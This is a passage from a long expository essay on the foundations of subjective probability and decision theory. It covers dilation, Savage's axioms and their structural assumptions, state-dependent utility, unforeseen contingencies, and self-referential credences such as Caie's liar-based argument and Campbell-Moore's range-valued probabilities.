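Measure-by-measure updating can also make an agent's beliefs less precise no matter what it learns, an effect statisticians call *dilation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example from Roger White. Suppose you know nothing about a claim X. Someone who knows whether X is true paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. They then write "X" on one side and "not X" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. They toss the coin, and it lands with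 "X" facing up.

With "X" facing up, the coin has landed heads if and only if X is true. A measure that gives X probability p therefore now gives heads probability p, and it would have given heads probability 1 − p if "not X" had faced up. If your credal set gives X every probability from 0 to 1, your probability for heads widens from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1, whichever side you see.

Suppose a ticket costs $40 and pays $100 on heads. Before looking at the coin, a maxmin agent values the purchase at $50 − $40 = $10. After looking, the purchase's lowest expected value is −$40, so the agent declines. If it can't commit to buying in advance, it would pay up to $10 not to look first.

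In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never has negative expected value for an agent that maximizes expected utility with one prior. Suppose such an agent gives X a probability of 0.8. If it sees "X", buying the ticket has an expected gain of $80 − $40 = $40. If it sees "not X", buying has an expected gain of $20 − $40 = −$20, so the agent doesn't buy. Looking first is worth $20 on average, compared with $10 for buying without looking. Under every measure in the maxmin agent's set, looking first is worth at least $10. The maxmin agent would still pay to keep the coin covered, although no expected utility maximizer with one of those measures as its prior would.

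White's own objection concerns belief. You know in advance that your probability for heads will become the whole range from 0 to 1, and by a principle called *reflection* you should already have the opinion you expect to have later. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that each measure in the set satisfies this principle. The two possible updated sets also differ, although they give heads the same range, because every member of one is certain that "X" is facing up and every member of the other is certain that it isn't. The visible side is also relevant, because if you were sure of X, seeing "X" would prove that the coin had landed heads. Several people with different precise opinions about X would all begin at 1/2 for heads and then disagree, even though none of them had reasoned badly.

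These replies make dilation much less strange as a change in belief. They don't help the maxmin agent that turns down the ticket, because it knows beforehand that it will decline whichever side it sees. A resolute agent would look and then buy the ticket as planned, while Bewley's rule would permit but not require an agent to buy it. The Encyclopedia also reports an argument by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele that part of Good's result still holds for agents with credal sets.

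## What the theorems require of states, acts and outcomes

In their argument from planning, Epstein and Le Breton drop the sure-thing principle but keep Savage's other axioms, some of which have little to do with choosing well. James Joyce separates *rationality axioms*, which an agent would be unreasonable to break, from *structure axioms*, which ensure that the agent has enough preferences for a theorem to apply. Neth applies this distinction to nontriviality (P5). A Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes breaks P5 without making any mistake. He may still think rain is likely, and the only consequence of breaking P5 is that nobody can discover his probabilities by offering him bets.

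Few real agents are like the monk, but Savage's theorem and Machina and Schmeidler's also rest on structural conditions that ordinary agents fail.

### How finely events must divide

Neth also treats P6, the continuity axiom, as a structure axiom. It requires infinitely many states. To see why, suppose there were finitely many. Among the events that the agent considers more likely than an impossible one, let X be a least likely one. By P6, the agent can divide the states into pieces that are each less likely than X. At least one piece must be more likely than an impossible event, which contradicts the choice of X.

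Savage's axioms require infinitely many states, but a person or computer with a finite memory can distinguish only finitely many. Franz Dietrich points out that the requirement is lopsided, since the axioms allow as few as two outcomes. Abdellaoui and Wakker call such richness axioms "nonnecessary" because an agent can maximize expected utility without satisfying them.

With few states, a sensible ranking of events by likelihood may fit many probability measures. If the cook judges only that the egg is more likely to be good than rotten, any probability of a good egg between 1/2 and 1 fits. Breaking the egg straight into the bowl was best only if that probability was above 7/8, so the ranking doesn't determine which act is best.

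A ranking may also fit no measure at all. De Finetti conjectured that a ranking always agrees with some probability measure if it meets a few conditions:

- It is complete and has no cycles.
- It puts no event below the impossible one, and puts the certain event above it.
- Adding the same non-overlapping event to two others never changes their order.

In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a five-state counterexample to the conjecture. The conjecture holds for fewer than five states, as *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) notes.

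To construct such a ranking, give states a, b, c, d and e the weights 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10, and rank events by their total weight. If two events overlap, compare only the parts they don't share. Exactly four pairs of non-overlapping events then tie, and the agent breaks the ties like this:

| Judged more likely | Judged less likely | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| a or c | d | 6 |
| a or d | b or c | 7 |
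| c or d | a or e | 11 |
| b or e | a, c or d | 12 |

This ranking meets all of de Finetti's conditions. But each column contains a, c and d twice and b and e once, so under any probability measure the two columns have the same total. The agent's judgments require the left column to have the larger total, so no measure fits them.

The logician Dana Scott later stated a condition that rules out such cases, and *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) explains it. The condition applies to two equally long lists of events when each state belongs to as many events in one list as in the other. If every event in the first list is at most as likely as its counterpart in the second, then the two events in each pair must be equally likely.

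This condition is arguably a demand of rationality. Suppose the agent holds a ticket on each event in the right-hand column and would pay a cent to swap each one for the ticket to its left. After four swaps, its tickets pay exactly what the old ones did in every state, and it is four cents poorer. But Scott's condition guarantees only that at least one measure fits, and with few states there are usually many. *A Counter Example to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern 2011) shows that a different argument for probability, the well-known one by the physicist Richard Cox, also fails when there are finitely many possibilities.

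The agent can avoid this difficulty by adding a long series of tosses of Savage's coin to its decision problem. It can then compare every event with sets of toss sequences, and only one measure will fit the enlarged ranking. Neth mentions the related proposal that a ranking of finitely many states should at least be *extendable* to a rich set, a requirement that the five-state ranking above fails.

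Adding the coin makes the ordering axiom (P1) much more demanding, because the agent must now compare every event in its original problem with every set of toss sequences. *Generalized Qualitative Probability* (2014) notes that a person may be reluctant to compare events from very different realms, such as a Republican winning the 1996 presidential election and a coin landing heads. Someone who makes Ellsberg's choices may likewise have no view on whether drawing a black ball is more likely than drawing one of 20 winning tickets out of 90. With the coin, an agent that can make all such comparisons has exact probabilities, but the dispute about ambiguity is largely about whether an agent must be able to make those comparisons.

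Other theorems use rich outcomes instead of rich states. If an agent maximizes expected utility and can distinguish very small differences in value, Ramsey's method reveals its exact probability for rain even if rain and dry weather are the only states. Machina and Schmeidler can't use this method, so they depend more on P6 than a defender of expected utility has to.

### Acts that nobody could choose

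Savage's theorem requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes. This seems reasonable when the states are colors of balls, because an experimenter can attach any prize to any color. It is much less reasonable if a state must specify the outcome of each of the agent's options.

*A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* (Schipper, 2016) gives the example of someone who can own a firm or not, and will end up with either $100 or nothing. A complete state gives the result of each action, so there are four states.

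| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own the firm | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Don't own it | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |

With two possible outcomes in each of four states, there are 2⁴ = 16 acts. Only two are actions the person can choose. A contract could in principle produce two more by making ownership depend on the state, for example by giving the person the firm in state 2 but not in state 3. Schipper calls the other twelve acts *incoherent*, because each assigns some state an outcome that no action produces there. One of them pays $100 in every state, including state 4, where the person gets nothing whatever they do.

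The constant acts that pay $100 in every state and $0 in every state are incoherent. This is awkward for Savage's theory because it compares outcomes by comparing constant acts, so postulates P3 and P5 both rely on them.

The number of acts also grows very fast. Three actions and three outcomes give 27 states and about 7.6 trillion acts. If outcomes can be any amount of money, an agent choosing among three actions must rank all functions from triples of numbers to numbers. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, object that most of these functions are artificial and that nobody could observe a choice between them.

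Schipper considers three repairs and finds none satisfactory. One keeps only the states in which every outcome results from some action, here states 2 and 3. All acts on those states are coherent, but the theorist then assumes that owning the firm always makes a difference, without evidence that the agent believes this.

Another repair keeps all the states but only the coherent acts. This leaves far fewer choices from which to infer the agent's beliefs. It also reveals nothing about the probability of a state in which every action has the same outcome. An expected utility maximizer can ignore such a state, but a maxmin agent can't always do so, as Schipper shows with these actions:

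| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | $132 | $0 | −$36 |
| b | $36 | $60 | −$36 |

Suppose the credal set contains two measures, which assign the three states probabilities (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). The lowest expected value is $24 for a and $20 for b, so the maxmin agent chooses a. If the agent leaves out state 3 and rescales the other probabilities, the lowest values become $44 for a and $48 for b, so it chooses b. Its choice therefore depends on whether it lists state 3, even though choosing a or b makes no difference in that state.

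The remaining option is to allow incoherent acts. Schipper notes that people sometimes sign self-contradictory contracts, which is partly why some contracts end up in court. But it is unclear what it means to prefer such an act.

Savage would probably have defended hypothetical choices. In a passage quoted in Karni's *States of nature and the nature of states* (2017), he says that asking people what they *would* do in a given situation is "just the right" method for a theory of how we should decide. This works for acts that are merely unavailable, such as a bet that no bookmaker offers. It works less well for the act that Robert Aumann described to Savage in a letter, "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise." *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that Savage's agent must also rank acts that it considers impossible, such as making a coin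 flip determine whether there is a nuclear attack. An agent without preferences about such acts violates P1, but it is hard to see why lacking them would be irrational. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory avoids these acts, but its axioms don't determine a unique measure.

A complete state is also impossible to observe. As Karni points out, a patient who has surgery at Johns Hopkins will never find out how the same operation would have gone at the Mayo Clinic, so nobody could settle a bet on the comparison. *States and Contingencies* (Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues, 2020) therefore distinguishes states from *contingencies*, which need not resolve all uncertainty but do allow observable choices. "The operation at Johns Hopkins succeeds" is a contingency for a patient who goes there. States and contingencies coincide in simple cases, such as a draw from an urn, but in harder cases the theorist must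 give up either complete states or observable preferences.

The choice of states even affects whether Ellsberg's respondents violate the sure-thing principle. Each of his four bets pays $100 or nothing, so there are 16 complete states, and only three of them correspond to colors. Schipper imagines someone who treats the urn as 30 balls of each color but adds one ball's worth of probability for a state in which bets I and IV pay and bets II and III do not. Bets I to IV are then worth about $34, $33, $66 and $67, so this person prefers I to II and IV to III while maximizing expected utility with a single prior. To conclude that a respondent has violated the principle, the experimenter must assume that the respondent gives no weight to the other 13 states. This makes the single prior harder to refute, but satisfying the principle also rules out less behavior than it seemed to.

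### Outcomes that are worth more in some states

In the same correspondence, Aumann described a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. The man thinks she has an even chance of surviving, but he would rather win $100 if she lives than if a coin lands heads, because money would mean little to him without her. By Savage's definition of belief, he considers her survival more likely than heads.

Savage's method goes wrong here because it assumes money is equally valuable in both states. The following three people have different beliefs but make all the same choices between bets on the operation, like the two people who made identical bets on the weather.

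| Person | Probability that she lives | Value of $1 if she lives | Value of $1 if she dies | Weight on $1 if she lives | Weight on $1 if she dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann's man | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| An optimist | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A pessimist | 0.2 | 16 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

Each weight is a state's probability multiplied by the value of a dollar in that state. All three people give a dollar four times as much weight if she lives as if she dies, so they rank every bet alike, and Savage's method assigns each of them a probability of 0.8 that she lives. Adding bets on a fair coin doesn't change this, because all three value a bet on heads at 62.5 percent of a bet on her survival.

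New evidence does not distinguish the man from the optimist. Suppose a test result is twice as likely if she is going to live. By Bayes's rule, the man's odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1 and the optimist's from 4:1 to 8:1. Both now give a dollar eight times as much weight in the state where she lives as in the state where she dies.

In the extreme case, money would be worthless to the man if his wife died, so he would be indifferent between all bets that differ only in what they pay if she dies. Chew and Sagi acknowledge that their definition, like Savage's, would then treat her death as virtually impossible. The theorem would assign it zero probability, even though it is the event he fears most.

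Savage admitted that this difficulty was serious, but replied that he could imagine the wife dying "medically" and yet being restored to her husband in good health. Karni finds it far-fetched that people reason this way. He suggests asking the man to imagine that a different treatment is certain to save her, while the bet still depends on whether the operation *would* have succeeded. Money then has the same value to him either way, and he is indifferent between this bet and one on the coin, which reveals that he gives the operation a 1/2 probability of success. But Karni admits that nobody can settle the bet if the new treatment replaces the operation.

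The man may still have a single measure. An observer can predict his bets perfectly using 0.8, but the right figure to give someone who asks him how dangerous the operation is would be 0.5, and the observer can't infer that from his money bets.

### States that the agent has not thought of

Savage's agent starts with a complete list of states, but real agents often leave out possibilities that matter. Dekel and colleagues give the example of someone who can buy an umbrella, save their money or invest it in Haiti.

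| Action | Rain, revolution in Haiti | Rain, no revolution | Dry, revolution in Haiti | Dry, no revolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy an umbrella | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Save | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Invest | −100 | 10 | −100 | 10 |

Suppose the person considers only the weather and assumes Haiti will stay calm. Investing then yields 10 whether or not it rains, which beats both alternatives. A friend remarks that there might or might not be a revolution. This remark is true whatever happens, yet it can change the decision. If rain has a probability of 1/2, the umbrella is worth 5.5, and investing is worth less once the probability of revolution exceeds about 4 percent.

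Dekel and colleagues use this kind of reaction to distinguish an unforeseen possibility from one with zero probability. Someone who had considered a revolution and ruled it out would ignore the friend's remark. We therefore can't represent the first person by adding revolution to their list and giving it zero probability. Some omissions don't matter, though. For example, a commuter with a good estimate of how long each route takes doesn't need to have thought of every roadwork or ambulance that could cause a delay.

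A person may also realize that "rain" is an incomplete description without knowing what is missing. The economist Paolo Ghirardato lets an act assign a set of possible outcomes to each state, so investing yields "−100 or 10" in both kinds of weather. With adapted axioms, he still derives a single probability measure over rain and dry weather. But the agent must now assign a value to "−100 or 10", and the measure does not determine that value. The agent can have a single measure over the states it lists because the ambiguity is now in the outcomes.

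Karni describes how a list of states can also grow when each state records the outcome of every action. In the firm example, two actions with two possible outcomes each gave four states.

- If the agent discovers a new outcome, such as a $50 loss, there are 3² = 9 states, five of them new.
- If it discovers a new action, such as leasing the firm, there are 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits in two according to what leasing would yield.

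Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø's *reverse Bayesianism* describes how probabilities should change after such discoveries. When an agent learns that some states are impossible, Bayes's rule removes them and preserves the ratios between the remaining probabilities. Reverse Bayesianism likewise preserves the ratios between the old states' probabilities when the agent adds new states. Suppose the four original states had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the agent gives the new states a total of 0.2 after discovering the possible loss. The old probabilities shrink by a fifth, to 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. If the agent instead discovers leasing, each old state splits in two, and the probabilities of the two parts add up to that of the old state.

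The rule doesn't determine whether the new states should get a probability of 0.2 or 0.02. The old ratios may also need revision. If the agent learns about the possible loss because the firm's accounts turn out to be false, it should probably doubt its earlier profit estimates too. A defender of the rule can treat the false accounts as ordinary evidence and apply Bayes's rule to them separately from the discovery of the new states.

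An agent that follows reverse Bayesianism can have one precise measure at every moment. But it has no initial prior from which all the later measures follow by Bayes's rule, because its first measure didn't cover the states it discovered later. The arguments from planning assume that the agent can compare plans for everything it might learn, but it can't plan for possibilities that haven't occurred to it.

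### One measure for each domain

The theorems might still apply to some of the events an agent faces. A gambler who is unsure about politics can have exact probabilities for roulette outcomes, and some theorists restrict the probability measure to such events. In Epstein and Zhang's theorem about unambiguous events, the agent's preferences determine both which events have probabilities and what those probabilities are.

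Kopylov's *Subjective Probabilities on “Small” Domains* requires less of this list. If an event has a probability, so must its complement. If every event in some partition of the states has a probability, so must the union of any two of them. Kopylov calls a collection of events with these properties a *mosaic*. Given a mosaic and suitably restricted axioms, he derives either expected utility or probabilistic sophistication for acts that depend only on events in the mosaic. He places no restriction on choices between ambiguous acts.

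Kopylov also simplifies the collection of events that the agent has to consider. Savage's proof needs a collection that contains every infinite union of its members. If states are infinite sequences of coin tosses, such a collection includes sets that cannot be built from events about finitely many tosses in any finite number of steps, even if each step can combine infinitely many sets. Kopylov shows that finite combinations are enough, though he still needs a version of P6 within the domain.

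These theorems leave open where the states come from. Epstein and Zhang take the states as given and say it is an open question whether two descriptions of the same situation could lead to different conclusions about which events are ambiguous. Schipper's treatment of Ellsberg's bets gives reason to worry that they could.

The restriction also does not cover some combinations of unambiguous bets. In Epstein and Zhang's four-color urn, 50 of the 100 balls are red or blue and 50 are green or blue. One ticket pays $100 if a ball drawn at random is red or blue, and another pays $100 if it is green or blue. Each ticket has a 1/2 chance of winning, but an agent that holds both tickets does not know the odds of winning $200.

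| Blue balls in the urn | Chance of $200 | Chance of $100 | Chance of $0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 25 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 50 | 50% | 0 | 50% |

The two tickets together have an expected payoff of $100 however their winning events are related, so an agent that cares only about the average can ignore that relation. It matters to an agent that dislikes risk, because the two tickets together could be anything from a sure $100 to an even gamble between $200 and nothing. The probabilities this agent assigns to the two events separately therefore don't determine how much it should pay for the second ticket once it has the first.

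Chew and Sagi allow an agent to have several domains, or "small worlds", each with its own measure. A domain is a self-contained collection of events that the agent can compare with one another by swapping outcomes. In their example, an urn holds 50 red balls numbered 1 to 50 and 50 other balls that are green or blue in an unknown proportion. The agent is indifferent to swapping prizes between any two red balls, and between green and blue. So drawing one of the first 25 red balls has measure one half in one domain, and drawing a green ball has measure one half in the other.

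Now suppose the agent can win $100 by betting either on red balls 1 to 25 or on green. Half of the balls are red, so multiplying the probabilities gives each bet a 1/4 chance of winning. An agent that combines its domains this way is indifferent between the bets, but a person with Ellsberg's preferences would rather bet on the red balls. Both have the same measure within each domain, so those measures don't determine how an agent chooses between domains.

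Important decisions often span several domains in this way. Someone who buys a house may have good statistics about fires, a rough idea about interest rates and almost no idea who will move in next door. Savage, too, called the manageable problems to which he applied his theory "small worlds", and *Making decisions in large worlds* recalls that he explained the idea with two proverbs. In a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large one you must cross some bridges when you come to them. Karni notes that an agent who constructs a single grand world must have consistent beliefs across problems, while one who treats each problem as its own small world need not.

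An agent could choose across domains by adopting one overall measure that agrees with all its local ones. But in the urn with numbered balls, the local measures don't imply that drawing a green ball is exactly as likely as drawing one of 25 given red balls, and a person who makes Ellsberg's choices doesn't treat the two as equally likely. The agent could instead keep a credal set, the set of all overall measures that agree with what it knows, and use a rule such as maxmin for choices that cross domains.

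## Beliefs and choices that affect what they are about

Every theory discussed so far, whether it uses one measure or a set, assumes that the probabilities of states stay fixed while the agent decides. A probabilistically sophisticated agent, for example, uses the same measure P to evaluate every act.

Machina and Schmeidler's proof depends on the agent's choice of bet not affecting the events it is about. Suppose a student can bet on passing an exam or on failing it, and either bet pays $100 if it wins. The student expects to pass but bets on failing, because anyone can fail on purpose. This choice doesn't show that the student thought failing was likelier, since the bet itself changed the probabilities. We then can't swap prizes between two events to learn which one the agent considers more likely, so the proof can't rely on P4* or its chain of swaps.

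Machina (2003), in *States of the World and the State of Decision Theory*, requires that the agent's choice of act not affect how likely the states are. A homeowner deciding whether to install a lightning rod can't treat "the house burns down" as a state, because the rod makes a fire less likely. The possible sizes of the lightning strike are suitable states.

| Act | Big strike | Small strike | No strike |
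|---|---|---|---|
| Install a rod | House burns, rod paid for | House survives, rod paid for | House survives, rod paid for |
| Don't install one | House burns | House burns | House survives |

*States and Eventualities* adds that decision theorists assume, usually without saying so, that states don't depend on how anyone observes the agent's preferences. If offering a bet on an event changes its chance, the response doesn't measure what the agent believed beforehand.

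Machina's solution works for the homeowner because lightning rods don't affect the weather. It works less well for *self-referential uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about a fact that depends on the agent's own beliefs or choices.

### Three ways a chance can depend on a belief

Let c be an agent's *credence* (degree of belief) that an event will happen, and let g(c) be the event's chance when the agent has that credence. An agent that knows both c and g(c) has a reason to change its credence unless g(c) = c, in which case the credence is *stable*.

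*Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (Bowen, 2021) discusses an example from Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss prefers people who lack confidence, and Alice can't hide how confident she is. If c is her credence that she'll be promoted, her chance of promotion is 1 − c. If her credence is 0.8, her chance is 0.2, and if she then lowers her credence to 0.2, her chance rises to 0.8. Only a credence of 1/2 matches the chance it produces.

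Alice could try Machina's approach. Suppose the boss draws a random number between 0 and 1 and promotes her if it is below 1 − c. The draw doesn't depend on Alice, so she can give each range of numbers a fixed probability. But the probability of promotion still depends on her own credence c, which brings her back to c = 1 − c.

In another of Bowen's cases, James is stuck in the Alps and must jump across a chasm, and the more confident he is, the better he jumps. If his chance of success equals his credence, every credence is stable. Suppose instead that his chance is 0.9 if his credence is at least 1/2, and 0.1 otherwise. Then the only stable credences are 0.1 and 0.9. James's evidence can't settle which to have, because each is correct if he has it. Accuracy can't settle it either, since the expected squared error is 0.09 in both cases.

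James has an excellent practical reason to be confident, because he wants to survive. But if that reason settles how confident he should be, his desires determine his beliefs, whereas the main argument for P4* was that beliefs should not depend on what the agent stands to gain. An observer might still infer a unique measure from James's preferences at a given moment, but complete knowledge of the situation would not single out one measure for him to have.

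In the third case, the boss promotes Alice exactly when her credence that she will be promoted is below 1/2. If it is below 1/2, she will get the promotion, so her credence is too low. If it is 1/2 or more, she will not get it, so her credence is too high. Bowen calls this kind of case the *probabilistic liar*, after the liar paradox, which concerns a sentence meaning "This sentence is false". The purest version is a sentence α that means "Alex's credence in α is less than 0.5".

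| Chance of the event | Stable credences |
|---|---|
| 1 − c | 1/2 |
| 0.9 if c is at least 1/2, otherwise 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| 1 if c is below 1/2, otherwise 0 | None |

If we plot g(c) against c, the stable credences lie where the graph meets the diagonal g(c) = c. A continuous graph must meet the diagonal somewhere, because it can't start below it at c = 0 or end above it at c = 1. The liar's graph never meets the diagonal because it jumps from 1 to 0 at c = 1/2. So a stable credence can fail to exist only if the chance jumps at some value of c.

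Alice could also doubt that her boss really behaves this way. Christensen (2007) describes an argument by Andy Egan and Adam Elga that a rational person should think it unlikely that their beliefs about a given subject are generally inaccurate. This may be good advice for someone who meets a stranger claiming to read minds. But if Alice has watched her boss follow the rule for years, she could doubt it only by ignoring good evidence. Alex can't respond this way either, because Alex defined the sentence and so can't doubt what it means.

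Such sentences are also hard to exclude from the language. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, imagines a candidate for prime minister named Smith, who says that he has little confidence in anything the next prime minister says that day. Smith will win, though he doesn't know it, so his remark applies to itself. We could forbid self-reference by ranking languages in levels, each describing only the probabilities of sentences at lower levels, or by treating "probably" as a grammatical operator like "not". Campbell-Moore objects that neither approach can easily handle statements that quantify over sentences, such as "Annie is certain that Billy is unsure about something".

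### Caie's argument for incoherent credences

In 2013, the philosopher Michael Caie used a liar sentence to argue that rational credences can violate the laws of probability. Bowen sets out the argument with an agent named Hiro and the sentence

(#) Hiro's credence in # is not at least 0.5.

Suppose Hiro can tell whether his credence in # is at least 0.5, so that he is more than 50 percent confident in the correct answer.

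1. Suppose his credence in # is not at least 0.5. Then he is more than 50 percent confident that it isn't. But that is what # says, so his credence in # is above 0.5, which is a contradiction.
2. His credence in # must therefore be at least 0.5. He is then more than 50 percent confident that it is at least 0.5, which is the negation of #.
3. His credences in # and in its negation therefore add up to more than 1.

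So Hiro can't both know his own beliefs this well and obey the laws of probability. Caie concludes that rationality doesn't always require obeying those laws, because otherwise it would sometimes require an agent to have poor access to its own beliefs.

He supports this with an argument about accuracy. Let Hiro's credence be c in # and d in its negation, and penalize each by the square of its distance from the truth. If c is at least 0.5, # is false and the total penalty is c² + (1 − d)², which has a minimum of 0.25 when c = 0.5 and d = 1. If c is below 0.5, # is true and the penalty is always above 0.25. So the most accurate credences Hiro can have are 0.5 in # and 1 in its negation, which sum to 1.5. If his credences sum to 1, the lowest penalty he can get is 0.5.

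This calculation treats credences as though Hiro could choose them for their effects. Greaves shows what that can lead to with the example of Emily, who can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − 0.5x, where x is her credence that the first child is there.

| Emily's credence in the child she sees | Chance that each other child comes out | Best credence for each of them | Expected total penalty |
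|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 10 × 0 = 1 |

Caie's method of scoring implies that Emily should be certain that there is no child in front of her. Most people would say that she has been offered a bribe and that she should believe what she sees. Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein explain this by distinguishing *epistemic acts*, which we judge by their effects, from *epistemic states*, which we judge by how well they fit the world. Bringing about certainty that there is no child might be useful, but that certainty would fit the world badly.

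In her doctoral thesis, *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) works out what else Caie's standard would require. In some cases an agent must have negative credences, give different credences to logically equivalent sentences, or fail to know its own credences. The last is especially awkward, since Caie gave up the laws of probability to preserve self-knowledge. The results also depend on which measure of accuracy we use. Campbell-Moore suggests that an agent should instead use its current credences to judge possible ones. This deals with Emily's bribe, because someone who sees a child won't regard it as accurate to deny that the child is there. But it doesn't give Hiro a stable exact credence, because if he knows his credence in #, he also knows whether # is true.

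Betting leads to similar trouble. Suppose Alex will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if α is true, at a price of c dollars, where c is Alex's credence in α. If c is at least 0.5, α is false and anyone can sell Alex a worthless ticket. If c is below 0.5, α is true and anyone can buy the ticket from Alex and collect $1. Alex loses at least 50 cents either way. Campbell-Moore concludes that in such cases an agent should not bet with its credences. That seems right, since Alex can work out which side of the bet will win, but it means giving up Savage's method of measuring belief through bets. The liar is therefore a poor argument for incoherent beliefs, though it is a better argument that bets can't always reveal what an agent believes.

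### Sentences that have only a range of probabilities

Campbell-Moore's own solution adapts a theory of truth that the philosopher Saul Kripke published in 1975. Kripke starts without settling whether any sentence about truth is true or false. He then settles "S is true" only once S itself is settled, and repeats this step until nothing changes. This process eventually settles ordinary sentences but never the liar sentence.

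For probabilities, Campbell-Moore starts with possible worlds, each of which assigns probabilities to all the worlds, including itself. "S has a probability of at least r" becomes true once the worlds where S is already true have a total probability of at least r, and false once the worlds where S is already false have a total probability above 1 − r. For example, suppose a fair coin lands heads in one world and tails in another, and let π be the sentence "the probability of π is not at least 1/2".

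1. "The coin lands heads" is true in the first world and false in the second.
2. "Heads has a probability of at least 1/2" therefore becomes true in both.
3. "It is certain that heads has a probability of at least 1/2" then also becomes true in both.

The sentence π never becomes true or false, because it would first have to be settled in some world. The only bounds on its probability are 0 and 1.

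| Sentence | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| π | 0 | 1 |
| Heads and π | 0 | 1/2 |
| Heads or π | 1/2 | 1 |

This also explains how an agent can know its own credences without contradiction. Caie's argument assumed that an agent whose credence is not at least 0.5 will be confident that it is not. Campbell-Moore restates the principle so that it applies only to settled facts about probability. If it is *true* that S has a probability of at least r, then this fact has a probability of 1. The sentence π no longer leads to a contradiction, since it is neither true that its probability is at least 1/2 nor true that it isn't.

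A drawback is that some laws of logic no longer have probability 1. Since neither π nor its negation is ever settled, "π or not π" isn't settled either. Campbell-Moore's second construction avoids this by using sets of ordinary probability functions, each of which gives "π or not π" probability 1. She takes this as a new argument for imprecise probabilities, because an agent with them can reason about some sentences in a way that an agent with exact probabilities can't.

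A range of credences can be tested for stability in each of the three earlier cases. The range is stable if it is the smallest range that contains all the chances its credences would produce.

- If the chance is 1 − c, every range centered on 1/2 is stable. For example, the range from 0.3 to 0.7 gives chances from 0.3 to 0.7.
- For James's jump, the range from 0.1 to 0.9 is stable, as are the exact credences 0.1 and 0.9.
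- For the liar, only the range from 0 to 1 is stable. A narrower range that extends across 1/2 still produces chances of both 0 and 1.

Ranges therefore give the liar case a stable answer, but they make the first case less determinate, because Alice had only one stable credence without them.

### Suspending judgment and the return of the paradox

Bowen reaches a similar view by asking what attitude an agent should have to α. In terms of plain belief, an agent can believe α, disbelieve it or suspend judgment. A credence of 0.5 can't count as suspending judgment about α, since it makes α false. Bowen argues that an agent suspends judgment by having a credal set, and that this is a definite attitude in its own right. On her account, the set represents the comparisons the agent makes, such as "A is at least as likely as B". Where its members disagree, the agent makes no comparison. For example,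 Alex may have no view about whether α is more likely than heads on a fair coin.

This weakens the laws of probability much less than Caie does, because every member of the set still obeys them. It also amounts to giving up completeness, as Bewley did for Ellsberg's urn, but here the reason isn't a lack of evidence, since learning more about α wouldn't narrow Alex's range. A maxmin agent would value a $100 ticket on α at nothing, and a $100 ticket against α at nothing too.

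The range is stable only if it leaves α unsettled. If "Alex's credence is less than 0.5" is false of someone whose credences range from 0 to 1, then Alex can tell that α is false and should give it a credence of 0, which makes α true. Bowen avoids this result by treating the liar as a case of indeterminacy.

But it is easy to write a sentence about the set itself:

(β) Some member of Alex's credal set gives β a credence below 0.5.

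If Alex's set includes every credence from 0 to 1, then β is true. Alex knows this, so every credence in the set should be 1. But then β is false, so every credence should be 0, which makes β true again. No set is stable, because β is definitely true or definitely false whichever set Alex has. Philosophers call this a *revenge problem*.

Bowen answers that Alex should have an *indeterminate* attitude to β, so that there is no fact about which credal set Alex has. Bowen represents this by a set of credal sets. A further sentence can then describe this larger set, and Bowen responds by adding another level of indeterminacy, and so on, so each new sentence is handled only at a level above the one it describes. This answer seems more plausible for people than for machines, since a program that stores its credal set in memory has a definite set that another program can read.

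Schechter's *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles* describes a paradox that needs even weaker assumptions. Let L be the claim that the rational credence in L is 0. Schechter assumes that it is never rational to give any credence to a claim of the form "A, and the rational credence in A is 0".

1. The rational credence in "L, and the rational credence in L is 0" is therefore 0.
2. The second half of that claim is equivalent to L, so the whole claim is equivalent to L. The rational credence in L is therefore 0.
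3. This is exactly what L says, so we have proved L.
4. The rational credence in a claim that we have proved isn't 0, which contradicts step 2.

The argument doesn't assume that every sentence is either true or false, or that an agent knows its own credences precisely. One response Schechter considers is that L has no rational credence at all. He points out that this response has a drawback, since L appears to be meaningful.

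### Keeping exact probabilities

A defender of a single measure can give up some self-knowledge instead. *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024) keeps classical logic and exact probabilities for all sentences, including sentences about their own probabilities. Anything provable from its axioms has probability 1, but having probability 1 doesn't guarantee that a sentence is true.

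They prove that one can't consistently add the axiom "if a sentence has probability 1, then the claim that it has probability 1 also has probability 1". The proof uses a sentence λ, which states that λ doesn't have probability 1. If λ did have probability 1, the new axiom would make the agent certain that it did. This contradicts λ, so the agent would also be certain that λ is false. So λ doesn't have probability 1. But that is what λ states, so we have proved λ, and it must have probability 1, which is a contradiction. An agent could still happen to have this kind of self-knowledge, as long as the axioms don't make it certain that it always will.

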